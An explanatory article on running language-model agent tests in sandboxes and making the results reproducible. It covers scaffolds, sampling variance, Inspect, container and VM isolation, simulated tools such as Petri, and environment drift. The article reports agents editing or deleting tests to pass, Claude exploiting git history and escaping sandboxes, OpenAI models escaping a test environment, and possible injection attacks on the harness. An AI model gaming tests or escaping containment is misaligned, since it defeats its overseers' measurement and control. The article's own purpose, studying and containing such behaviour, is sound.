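# Sandboxed and reproducible testing of language model behaviour

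## What a behavioural test consists of and what it means to repeat one

A behavioural test of a language model puts the model in a chosen situation and records what it does. Some tests measure ability, such as how many programming problems the model can solve. Others measure conduct, such as whether the model follows its instructions or cheats when cheating is easier. Early tests mostly posed a question and marked the answer. Many current tests give the model a computer to work on, which raises the practical problems of letting the model act without doing harm and enabling a second team to reproduce the first team's result. Methods for both are still new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took comments on a draft guide to automated tests until the end of March 2026. The notice accompanying the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes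 consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### The parts of a test

In an invented study, a team gives a coding agent 100 tasks. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and using tools such as a command line. Each task is a small program with a fault, plus automatic tests that fail because of the fault. The team instructs the agent to repair the program, but the agent can also make the tests pass by editing them. The team wants to know how often it edits the tests.

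The study is invented, but models do behave this way. In its *Best Practice* guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists removing failing test assertions among the shortcuts by which models score well without solving the task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a machine-learning task with written rules about the data, and 10 of 312 runs broke the rules.

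A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. On its own it only produces text. A separate program, the scaffold, gives the model its instructions, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. The commands available to the model are called its tools. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested the coding model Devstral-2 with two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It solved 63.5% of them with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. Such a score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "an agent" as the combination of the two.

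The agent works in an environment, which consists of the files, the installed software, the limits on memory and time, and any network connection. A run is one attempt at one task, and the transcript is the full record of that run, with inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, then scores the run.

What a test measures depends on what its grader examines. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the grader should check whether the database contains a reservation. In the invented study, a grader that only ran the tests would count every successful tampering as a repair, so the team's grader compares the test files before and after each run. The danger is real, since the ten rule-breaking runs that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found included the seven highest scores in the experiment.

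Even settings that seem minor are part of a behavioural test. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave one model the same school mathematics problems twice and changed only the maximum answer length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens, because every answer broke off at the limit, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Verma also scored one saved set of answers using three rules for picking out the final number, and the accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

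The way a model is served is also part of the test, but it is easy to forget when researchers can't see it. Researchers can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep, on their own machines. They have to rent other models by sending requests to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider serves a model. The provider then chooses the hardware, the serving software and the numerical precision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities".

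### One output is one draw

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text before the next step. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities computed for each of its tokens.

Suppose the invented agent has just read a failing test, and the next token determines which file it opens. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the program file and 0.3 to the test file, the agent will open the test file in about three runs out of ten, and everything it reads and writes afterwards will depend on which file it opened. The model's behaviour is therefore a probability distribution over outputs, and any single output is one draw from it. A setting called temperature controls how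 varied the draws are, though in practice even its lowest value does not make them identical.

The differences compound with agents. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models through two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each, for 60,000 runs. Within one configuration, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten passes through the tasks. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended in different approaches to the problem. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. Scores on a single task can vary even more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

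The invented team therefore runs each of its 100 tasks five times, which makes 500 runs. The agent edits the tests in four of the five runs on ten tasks, and in none of the runs on the other ninety. That gives 40 runs out of 500, or 8%. This figure is an average across tasks with very different rates, which are 80% on the ten tasks and, as far as five runs can show, zero on the rest. At that 80% rate, a team that ran one of the ten tasks only once would have a one-in-five chance of seeing no tampering.

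### What a sandbox does for research

An agent with a command line can delete files, send messages and attack other computers. In 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* links the incident to new calls for better testing environments. Researchers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that their actions affect nothing outside it.

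The sandbox is meant to contain harm and to give every run the same starting conditions. The files and software should be the same, and in the same state, on the first run, on the five-hundredth and on another team's machine. The glossary of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists both purposes of sandboxing: reducing security risks and making evaluations more portable.

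A sandbox can keep a model's actions from affecting the outside world and still fail to keep one run from affecting the next. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history from earlier runs. Git records successive versions of code, so the history held traces of previous attempts. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any action reached the world outside the test, but the measurement was compromised because a later run was no longer an attempt at the same task.

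A shared folder would affect the invented study differently, by hiding tampering. Suppose all five runs on a task used the same folder and the agent edited the tests in the first run. The later runs would start with tests that already passed, so the agent would have no reason to edit them. The team would record one case of tampering instead of the four that separate folders would have revealed, and the measured rate would fall even though the agent had not changed.

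An agent that gets a fresh copy of the files for every run but also has an open internet connection starts from the same state each time and can still do damage. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each run its own container, a packaged environment that shares the core of the host machine's operating system. Nothing carried over from one run to the next, and the network led only to the model's endpoint. They could not keep the endpoint itself constant, and they point out that no team using a hosted model can, because the software builds, load and routing behind it may change at any time.

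### Reproducing and replicating a result

The usual vocabulary for repeated experiments in computing comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a team *reproduces* another team's result when it obtains that result, to a stated precision, with the same procedure and measuring system under the same operating conditions. For a computational experiment, this means using the original team's artifacts, which ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines as the digital objects that the team created for the study or that the experiment generated, such as programs, input data and raw results. A team *replicates* another team's result when it obtains that result with a different measuring system, which for a computation means artifacts that it developed completely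 independently. Researchers who repeat their own work show *repeatability*.

ACM swapped the meanings of "replication" and "reproduction" in 2020, so older papers need careful reading. A "Results Replicated" badge from before mid-May 2020 certifies what ACM now calls reproduction.

The definitions seem clear enough when applied to the invented study. A second team would be attempting a reproduction if it downloaded and reran the first team's tasks, scaffold and grader, and a replication if it wrote its own hundred faulty programs and its own grader.

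Neither "reproduction" nor "replication" exactly describes repeating a test on a rented model. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, when they tried to repeat published studies that used OpenAI's models. They fully reproduced none of the five studies they could run. Reproduction requires the same measuring system under the same conditions, but part of that system is on the provider's servers, where the second team can't inspect it or keep it unchanged. The work isn't quite replication either, because that requires independent materials and the second team is using the first team's prompts and code. Angermeir and colleagues described their work as falling in a grey area between the two and used the terms interchangeably.

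Sometimes researchers cannot repeat a test because the model is no longer available. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models on one commercial endpoint in May and June 2026. By mid-August, the provider had withdrawn four of them.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) draws a workable distinction between exact reproduction, which applies to archived outputs that anyone can analyse again, and statistical replication, which covers new outputs (a looser use of "replication" than ACM's). For example, Sarkar saved 293 raw outputs, so other researchers can still rerun several of the analyses even though half the models are no longer available. A second team can meet the strict definition with an open-weight model, because it can load the same weights on its own machines.

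### What has to come out the same

ACM's definitions mention a stated precision but don't specify what the second team should compare. Depending on the claim, the right comparison might be between the texts the model wrote, the rates at which a behaviour occurred, or the conclusions the two teams drew. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) makes a similar division for computational experiments in general, between the outcome, its analysis and its interpretation. Verma makes one for language models, ranging from exact replay at the strict end to agreement between aggregate scores at the loose end.

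Identical text means the same tokens in the same order. An engineer tracing a software fault needs it, and an auditor reconstructing an incident may too. It is also the standard for a claim about a single event, for example that the agent deleted a failing test on one task and then reported a repair. A saved transcript is enough to support such a claim, without regenerating the text. Regenerated text often differs from the original. Verma compared the answers of three models with and without prefix caching, a speed-up that reuses earlier computation when prompts begin alike. Although the software always chose the most likely next token, the text differed on 34 to 47% of the problems. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points. Between 1 and 2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and a roughly similar share went from wrong to right.

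A rate can thus stay the same while the text behind it changes, and claims about how often a model does something require only the rate to repeat. "The agent edits the tests in 8% of runs" calls for a second measurement that agrees within a stated error, as does any claim about the size of a difference between two models. Even an exact match can mislead, because a second team might find 40 tamperings in 500 runs, one on each of 40 tasks, and get the same 8% although the agent was behaving quite differently. Scores can also hide differences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that when a grader gives different courses of action the same score, close agreement between runs shows that the scoring is stable, not that the agent is deterministic.

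A conclusion can still hold when the measured rate changes. If the second team finds 12%, its result still supports the claim that this agent sometimes edits tests, but not the claim that it does so in fewer than one run in ten. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* defines reproducibility as reaching the same conclusion, even if the data and analysis differ. That standard suits broad claims, such as which of two models cheats more or whether a safeguard helps, but it is too lax for claims that include a number.

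Some conclusions from a study are also much firmer than others. Sarkar ranked eight models by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt, then redrew the sample of prompts thousands of times to see whether the ranking held. The last-place model stayed last in 99% of the redraws, but the first-place model stayed first in only 68%. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared a larger and a smaller model over more than 150 runs of each, and the larger one came out ahead by 7.1 standard errors, far beyond what chance would produce. Comparing a single run of each would still have favoured the smaller model 28% of the time, so someone who repeated the study that way could have reached the opposite conclusion without making any mistake.

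### The invented study a year later

Suppose a second team runs the invented study's published tasks and code a year later and finds 16 tamperings in 500 runs, about 3%, compared with the first team's 8%. The model may have become more honest, but many other things may have changed as well.

| Part | What may differ a year later |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider has withdrawn it, or serves a newer version under the same name |
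| Provider's servers | The provider has changed the numerical precision, the length limits or the serving software |
| Scaffold | A new release gives the model different instructions or cuts long transcripts differently |
| Tools | Updated commands print different messages, which the model reads and reacts to |
| Tasks | The published tasks have entered the training data of a newer model |
| Environment | A newer software package makes a test fail for a reason unrelated to the planted fault, or the machine has less memory |
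| Grader | The second team counts as tampering only the deletion of a test, and the first team counted any edit |
| Chance | Nothing has changed, and 500 new draws give a different count |

The total alone cannot separate these explanations, but the results for each task narrow them down. The sixteen tamperings could come from four tasks at the old rate of four runs in five, with none in the other six. The second team would then look first at what had changed in those six tasks and their environments. Or they could come from all ten tasks at about one run in three, which would suggest the cause is something every run shares, such as the model, its settings or the scaffold. To tell the two patterns apart, the second team needs the first team's result for every run of every task.

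## Isolating the actions of the model under test

The scaffold, not the model, carries out an agent's commands, so researchers can choose where each command runs and what it can reach. This choice matters even in tests unrelated to security. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, and it warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal.

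### One tool call, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes an open-source testing program called Inspect. Suppose the invented team uses Inspect, and the agent wants to know which of a program's tests fail. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation gives the path of such a request:

1. Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox, sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request to run the tests from the command line.
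2. Inspect calls the code of the command-line tool. This code also runs outside the sandbox, as part of the evaluation program.
3. The tool's code hands the command to a function named `exec()`, which sends it into the sandbox. The tests run there, on that run's own copy of the files.
4. The function brings back whatever the command printed and whether it succeeded.
5. Inspect adds this result to the conversation and calls the model again, which chooses its next action.

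Inspect returns foreseeable errors, such as a command that times out or lacks permission, to the model, which can then try something else. If the connection to the sandbox breaks, Inspect marks the run as failed and doesn't pass the error to the model. This keeps infrastructure faults out of the record of the model's behaviour. Two defaults can still distort that record. Inspect may retry a command that timed out, so a command that changes files could take effect more than once. And when a command prints more than 10 megabytes, the built-in sandboxes drop the beginning of the output without reporting an error.

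UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the separation of inference (computing the model's output) from execution (running the model's commands) as a distinctive feature of Inspect. This separation protects whatever stays outside the sandbox, which in the invented study includes the team's password for the model provider, the original test files and the log. If an agent deletes every file it can find, it destroys only its own run. The separation also lets a team replace a container with a virtual machine without rewriting the agent.

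A program outside the sandbox has to read the text that the agent's commands produce, and UK AISI itself names this as a weakness. The institute warns that sandboxed agents might in future try to reach Inspect's own Python code through injection attacks, which pass off instructions as data. It was still considering countermeasures when it released the toolkit in August 2025.

A more ordinary gap comes from step 2, because only the work that a tool sends through `exec()` or a similar function happens in the sandbox. A tool that downloads web pages in its own code does so outside the sandbox, whatever the sandbox's network settings. Inspect's sandbox types also include "local", which runs the commands directly on the researcher's machine with no isolation.

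### Tools, host and network

UK AISI's guidance for choosing a sandbox classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping to or damaging the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can reach. A team can be strict on one axis and lax on another, and strictness has different drawbacks on each.

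Restricting an agent's tools also limits what the test can observe. If the invented team gave its agent no way to edit files, it would measure a tampering rate of zero and learn nothing about the model. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 safety tests for agents and found that 26 of them offer only a fixed set of tools. They argue that a model that is safe when it can only write text may become unsafe once it has tools, so a result obtained with few tools does not carry over to an agent with many.

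Host isolation depends mainly on the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which an ordinary container shares with its host. An agent that gained control of the shared kernel would also control the host and every other sandbox on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has built its own testing platform on Inspect. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes the platform's two levels of protection. At the "standard" level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container. The "strict" level removes special privileges and puts a boundary between the sandbox and the host's kernel. The boundary may be gVisor, a program that imitates a kernel and handles the sandbox's requests itself, or a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

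According to METR, most tasks run unchanged at the strict level, but some break. Programs built for 32-bit processors fail by default in its microVMs. One type of microVM also stops browsers that set up their own sandbox. None of the hardened options can use a graphics processor, so if a test has the agent train a neural network, the training has to run in an ordinary container.

Strict settings can also slow an agent down. In one of METR's microVM configurations, a loop that started short programs one after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 in a more open configuration. The delay arose because each program had to wait until the system had recorded its start, not because of the virtual machine. The difference disappeared when 64 such loops ran at once, but a delay like this could still lower the score of an agent working against a time limit.

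Network isolation prevents the agent from accessing documentation and software that the researchers forgot to install. A team can compromise by permitting a few named hosts, but it may leave one out. At METR's strict level, the platform reports no error for a forgotten host, so the omission appears only as failed connections inside the runs. A researcher who reads only the scores could attribute the resulting failures to the model's incompetence.

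A team can easily leave internet access on by mistake. Inspect turns the network off in Docker containers that it configures itself, but a team that supplies its own configuration replaces this default. Docker then allows outbound internet access unless the new configuration forbids it.

Some model providers also offer web search and code execution tools that run on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR advises researchers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access, and to leave these tools off in high-risk tests unless the test is about them.

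### Containers, clusters and virtual machines

UK AISI's toolkit can run sandboxes with Docker, Kubernetes or Proxmox. Docker runs containers on a single machine. Kubernetes distributes containers over a cluster, and starts and stops them as demand changes. Proxmox manages virtual machines. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* recommends choosing between them by matching the containment to the risk of the work.

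| | Docker containers | Kubernetes cluster | Proxmox virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Containers share the host's kernel | Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, unless the cluster adds gVisor or microVMs | Each virtual machine has its own kernel |
| Speed | Fast to start | Fast to start once a machine has the software image | Slower, because each virtual machine boots an operating system |
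| Scale | Limited by one machine | Many machines | Fewer sandboxes per machine, because each needs memory for an operating system |
| Suitable risk | Tasks where the main worry is accidental damage | The same tasks in large numbers, and riskier ones with a hardened kernel boundary | Cyberattack tests and other high-risk work |

Kubernetes solves a problem of scale, but by itself it does not separate the agent from the host any better than Docker does. Researchers often run the agent in its container as a user without administrator rights, but UK AISI warns them not to rely on this to contain an adversarial model, because a capable one may obtain those rights within the container. The institute also leaves researchers to install security updates for Docker and the host.

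A single machine may be enough for a study of 500 runs. By default, Inspect runs twice as many Docker sandboxes at once as the machine has processors. A machine with 16 processors would run 32 at a time and finish in about 16 rounds. If each run took ten minutes, the study would take under three hours.

Larger studies need more equipment and work. To use UK AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect*, the plugin for clusters, a team needs an existing cluster and may have to adapt the software to it. Sandboxes that share a machine can also disturb one another, so Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documentation recommends a resource limit on every container to stop a faulty or malicious program from using up the resources the others need. Virtual machines also take some effort to set up, because the public package of UK AISI's *A Proxmox Sandbox Environment for Inspect* is only a placeholder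 and researchers have to install the plugin from source.

Teams can also rent sandboxes. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* connects Inspect to two commercial cloud services, Daytona and Modal. The sandboxes run on the cloud service, while Inspect runs on the researcher's own machine.

### Letting another model write the replies

A team can avoid running any commands by having a second language model read each tool call and write the output the tool would have returned. The tested model might ask to delete a customer database and read that the deletion succeeded, although no database existed.

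In ToolEmu (2023), an early system of this kind, GPT-4 simulated 311 tools across 144 test cases. According to Li and colleagues, the method took about 15 minutes where a real sandbox took about eight hours. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be real-world risks. The remaining 31.2% is the share of alarms that were false. Li and colleagues call it a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags. The figure also doesn't measure how many failures ToolEmu missed. If a simulated version of the invented study reported 40 tamperings and reviewers confirmed them at the same rate, about 28 would be confirmed.

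Anthropic launched Petri, the main current example, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the nonprofit has since taken over its development.

A researcher gives Petri seed instructions that describe a situation to explore. An auditor model invents suitable tools, sends messages to the model under test and writes the result of every tool call. It can also roll the conversation back and continue in a different direction. A judge model then scores the transcripts. According to Anthropic, researchers usually construct environments and read transcripts by hand, and Petri automates much of this work. Simulating the tool results also removes most of the containment problem, because the tested model's commands never run.

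The weak point of using a model to simulate an environment is consistency. A real computer keeps track of every file that an agent has changed, but a simulating model has to work out the changes itself. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on this by giving each one the current state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code, then asking for the tool's reply and the resulting changes. The models got the resulting state right at least 97% of the time when an action changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it changed something. For actions that made five changes, no model was right more than 4% of the time.

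The test was severe in some ways. Liu and colleagues counted a state as wrong if any part of it differed, including details such as timestamps that nobody could predict without running the code. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning for these results, and stronger models have appeared since. The test was lenient in another way, because it didn't require the models to remember earlier changes, as a simulator that has only the conversation must.

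The errors are also hard to notice. For four of the models, among actions that should have made at least three changes, 50 to 64% of wrong state predictions came with a reply that exactly matched the real tool's. In a simulated version of the invented study, the agent might delete a failing test and read that the file was saved. If the simulated state then omitted the deletion, the next test report would list the deleted test as still failing. The agent would be reacting to an event that could not happen on a real computer, so its later actions would be poor evidence of how it behaves on one.

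It is less clear how far such errors change the overall rate of bad behaviour, and no fixed correction can convert a simulated rate into a real one. Li and colleagues state that more realistic tests consistently show more unsafe behaviour than less realistic tests of similar risks. That would suggest simulation understates the problem, whereas ToolEmu's false alarms suggest the opposite. But Li and colleagues compared separate tests, each with its own tasks and graders, and only one of the 40 they catalogued uses a language model to imitate tools.

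Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) report the evidence closest to the invented study in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They used Petri to look for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a good score, and gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real use. The transcripts became harder to tell from real ones, but the rate of hacking did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses simulated coding tests, but the experiment did not compare simulation with real execution, because the auditor was simulating in both conditions.

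Some test designers use ordinary code to track the state of the simulated environment. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes simulated tools that update a state held in memory and never contact a real service or run a shell command. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tests agents on personal applications with tools simulated in code, and compares the simulated tools' replies with those of the real tools from the same starting state. On two measures of textual similarity, the simulated replies scored roughly three times as high as those of a baseline simulator. *AgentCanary* (2026) stays closer to a real system, and its agents run real commands in a Linux container where controlled local services stand in for mail, websites and business software. The effects of an agent's actions persist, including when it leaves a job half done or recovers from an error.

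### The choice for the invented study

The hypothetical team needs real execution because tampering involves changing files, and the agent decides what to do next after reading real test results. The team could first use Petri to try many wordings of the instructions in simulation, then build real tasks only for those that seem to provoke tampering.

The agent gets a command line and a text editor, which are enough for both an honest repair and a dishonest one. The team should leave the test files editable, since protecting them would prevent the behaviour it wants to count. It keeps the grader's copies of the original test files outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot change them.

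The sandbox has no network access. In advance, the team installs every package that the programs need. Inspect contacts the model from outside the container, so the container does not need the one connection that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka left open in theirs, to the model's endpoint. The team also turns off the provider's web search, because the agent might use it to find a published repair.

Docker containers are a reasonable choice here because the tasks are small, the instructions give the agent no reason to attack the host, and 500 runs fit on one machine. The team uses a machine that holds no private data and no passwords for other systems except the one Inspect needs to call the model, and gives the containers no write access to the machine's own folders. METR would go further, since it recommends its strict level for any test that can run that way. Small repair tasks probably can,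 so if the team already has gVisor, the extra protection would take little effort to add.

### The same study with cyberattacks

Suppose the 100 tasks require the agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, and the team counts how often it succeeds. The agent needs security software as well as its command line, and may need administrator rights on its own machine. Taking these away would make the test safer but would also lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model's skill.

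The network can no longer be off entirely, because the agent has to reach the server. The team connects the two machines through an internal network with no route to the outside. Inspect can give each run several named machines connected in this way. If a task needs something from the internet, such as a software package, the team puts a copy on the internal network.

Virtual machines replace the containers in this test, partly for safety. An agent that does well on the test is good at finding weaknesses in computers, and it might find one in the software that sandboxes it. Virtual machines also make the test more realistic. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building practice networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software. A Linux container can't supply a Windows server,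 because it has to use its host's Linux kernel.

This setup makes the team's testing slower and more laborious. Each run now needs at least two virtual machines, so fewer runs fit on the same hardware. METR also recommends that a person review tool calls as they happen in high-risk runs and stop any run that exceeds its scope, which is hard to do for hundreds of runs at once.

Simulated tools would be a poor substitute for real ones, because a language model that wrote the server's replies would also determine whether each attack worked. The resulting success rate would partly measure that model's predictions about computer security.

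UK AISI also runs tests in which the agent's task is to escape its sandbox. Because the inner sandbox is itself under test, the team needs a second boundary around it that does not depend on the first. gVisor imitates some parts of a kernel that look dangerous to leave open but have no effect on the host, so METR advises researchers to score such a test by whether the agent reached the host.

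## Keeping the environment the same from run to run

A test environment can change even if the researchers leave it alone, because other people maintain much of the software and many of the websites it relies on. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out at a command line, went through human review and automated checks before its release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the set in *Benchmarks as Software* and repaired 28 tasks. Changes to packages, online services or web pages since the release had affected twelve of them. Eight had an environment or resource limits that could stop a correct solution from running reliably.

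Such faults usually lower scores, but they can also raise them. In one task, a broken build left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong outputs. Fixing the fault lowered the pass rate from 53.3% to 36.7%.

### Software packages

A container starts from an image, a stored file system that includes the installed software. Docker builds the image from a recipe called a Dockerfile, which names a base image, often by a tag such as `alpine:3.21`. Publishers can move a tag to a newer image. According to Docker's *Building best practices*, this tag might mean version 3.21.1 on one day and 3.21.4 three months later. Installation commands without version numbers also fetch whatever is newest on the day of the build.

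A digest is a long number computed from the image's contents, so a changed image has a different digest. A team that requests an image by digest gets that image or an error. Inspect's default Docker sandbox uses a tag, and UK AISI tells researchers who want control over updates to write a digest into their own configuration. However, an image pinned this way receives no security fixes until someone changes the digest.

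In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how rebuilding an image affects test results. They took 1,929 archived results from a self-modifying coding agent and reran the tests on its saved code. No model was involved, so the code could not vary. When they replaced the pinned images with newer builds, the majority verdict of three runs changed in 16 cases, or 0.83%. Eight of these went from failing every time to passing every time. The old images' logs showed errors in the test suite, so pinning may have preserved a fault along with the rest of the environment.

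The team also needs to keep a copy of the image, because the build instructions may not produce it again. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build images from the Dockerfiles in 2,000 GitHub repositories. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those were identical bit for bit when rebuilt. Many of the differences, such as timestamps and leftover logs, would not affect a test. The 44% that failed to build are a bigger problem for anyone repeating a study.

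A lock file fixes the versions of a program's packages, as a digest fixes the contents of an image. It lists the exact version of every package the program uses, including the packages that those packages need. Without a lock file, package updates can break a program. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) took Python projects whose tests passed with the packages of their own time and updated the packages to July 2025 versions. At least one test then failed in 36.8% of the projects. For older projects with no lock file, the same work filtered Python's package index to show only the versions available on a chosen date.

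Locking can also penalise correct work. Ding and colleagues built an offline package store from the reference solution, the known correct answer supplied with each task. They tried it on 11 tasks chosen because their reference solutions changed a package version. The reference solution passed on all 11, but 6 of 15 other solutions that the benchmark had accepted failed because they needed versions missing from the store. All six passed once the missing packages were added. The sample was too selective to show how common the problem is, but it shows that a passing reference solution is not enough to validate a locked environment.

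### Leftover files and the clock

Using a new container for every run prevents files left over from one run from affecting the next. The image never changes, and deleting the container deletes everything the agent wrote in it. Inspect does this by default. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring software for deployment, also gives each run its own Docker service and internal network, and removes them afterwards.

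Starting each run in a new container does not reset anything outside the container, such as a shared package cache or a database on another machine. Tests within the same run can also still interfere with each other. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a paper about a system for repairing unreliable tests, describes tests that fail because others running at the same time overwrite their settings. Running the tests one at a time avoids this but takes longer.

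The clock is easy to overlook because it affects the result only when a program uses the date. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) describes a fault in a date library where the correct output for a day in April 2020 is "4 months ago". A successful test for this fault first sets the current date to 22 August 2020. Without that step, the correct program would now give an answer in years and the test would fail. If the invented study contained such a task without a fixed date, no honest repair could make the test pass, and any resulting tampering by the agent would be partly due to the date of the run.

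Setting the date inside one test doesn't change it for other programs. A team can instead give the whole container a false date, but secure connections may then fail because their certificates appear out of date. The false clock also has to keep running, or programs that wait for a few seconds to pass will wait forever. Even then, some timing faults remain. *FlakyGuard* includes a test that failed because it read the clock twice and got two slightly different times.

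### Memory and processors

In early 2026, Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard, and that up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the discrepancy to how the cluster enforced resource limits.

Container software has two memory settings, the amount reserved for a container and the amount at which the system kills it. Anthropic's cluster used the task's recommended amount for both, so a momentary peak could end a run. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed that amount temporarily. When the system kills a container for using too much memory, the agent leaves no working solution, and the result looks the same as a failure by the model unless the log records the cause.

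Anthropic then compared six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

Fewer crashes explain only part of that rise. Up to three times the recommended resources, the score changed no more than it would by chance, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The extra resources let agents use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing several large data-science packages and ran out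 of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

The effect of computing resources is smaller on less demanding tasks. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Grading saved code is even less sensitive to resources. When Ding and colleagues reran their archived results with a quarter of a processor instead of four processors, the majority verdict changed in 2 of 1,929 cases.

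Anthropic recommends that test designers state both the resources reserved for each task and the limit at which the task is killed, and set the two close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met this standard. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the configurations are known to match. It saw an effect in the same direction across several of its own models, but has not rigorously tested other developers' models.

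In the invented study, tight memory could raise or lower the tampering rate. If a container stops early, the agent has no chance to edit the tests, which lowers the rate. But if the test suite keeps running out of memory, even a correct repair appears to fail, and the agent may edit the tests instead.

### Time limits and the scaffold's version

Time limits can have larger effects than memory. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed runs had run out of time. With OpenAI's GPT 5.4, the Codex scaffold scored about 20 points higher than the Terminus-2 scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when the time limit was up to 32 times as long, so the gap under the normal limit was mainly due to speed.

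Under a fixed time limit, the model's working time also varies between runs, because the limit includes time spent waiting for the model's endpoint. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but it has not measured the effect. Spreading runs over several days averages out some of this variation. A token limit does not depend on server speed, but it also affects the score, so researchers have to report it.

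The scaffold needs its own fixed version, because in a set-up like Inspect's it runs outside the sandbox and the image's digest does not cover it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks with two scaffolds each, and found that the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of scaffold. A team studying one model can't rely on that average, because the scaffold can matter as much for that model as it did for GPT 5.4.

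A scaffold's default settings are also part of its version. Terminus-2 summarises a long conversation when fewer than 8,000 tokens of space remain. In some runs with two open-weight models, Buchanan and colleagues found that this was too late to leave room for another turn, so they raised the threshold to 131,000. A scaffold can also depend on software in the container image. Claude Code crashed in Terminal-Bench containers that lacked a common package of system utilities. The developer Z.ai fixed this and similar problems, and reported that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 52.4% to 57.9%.

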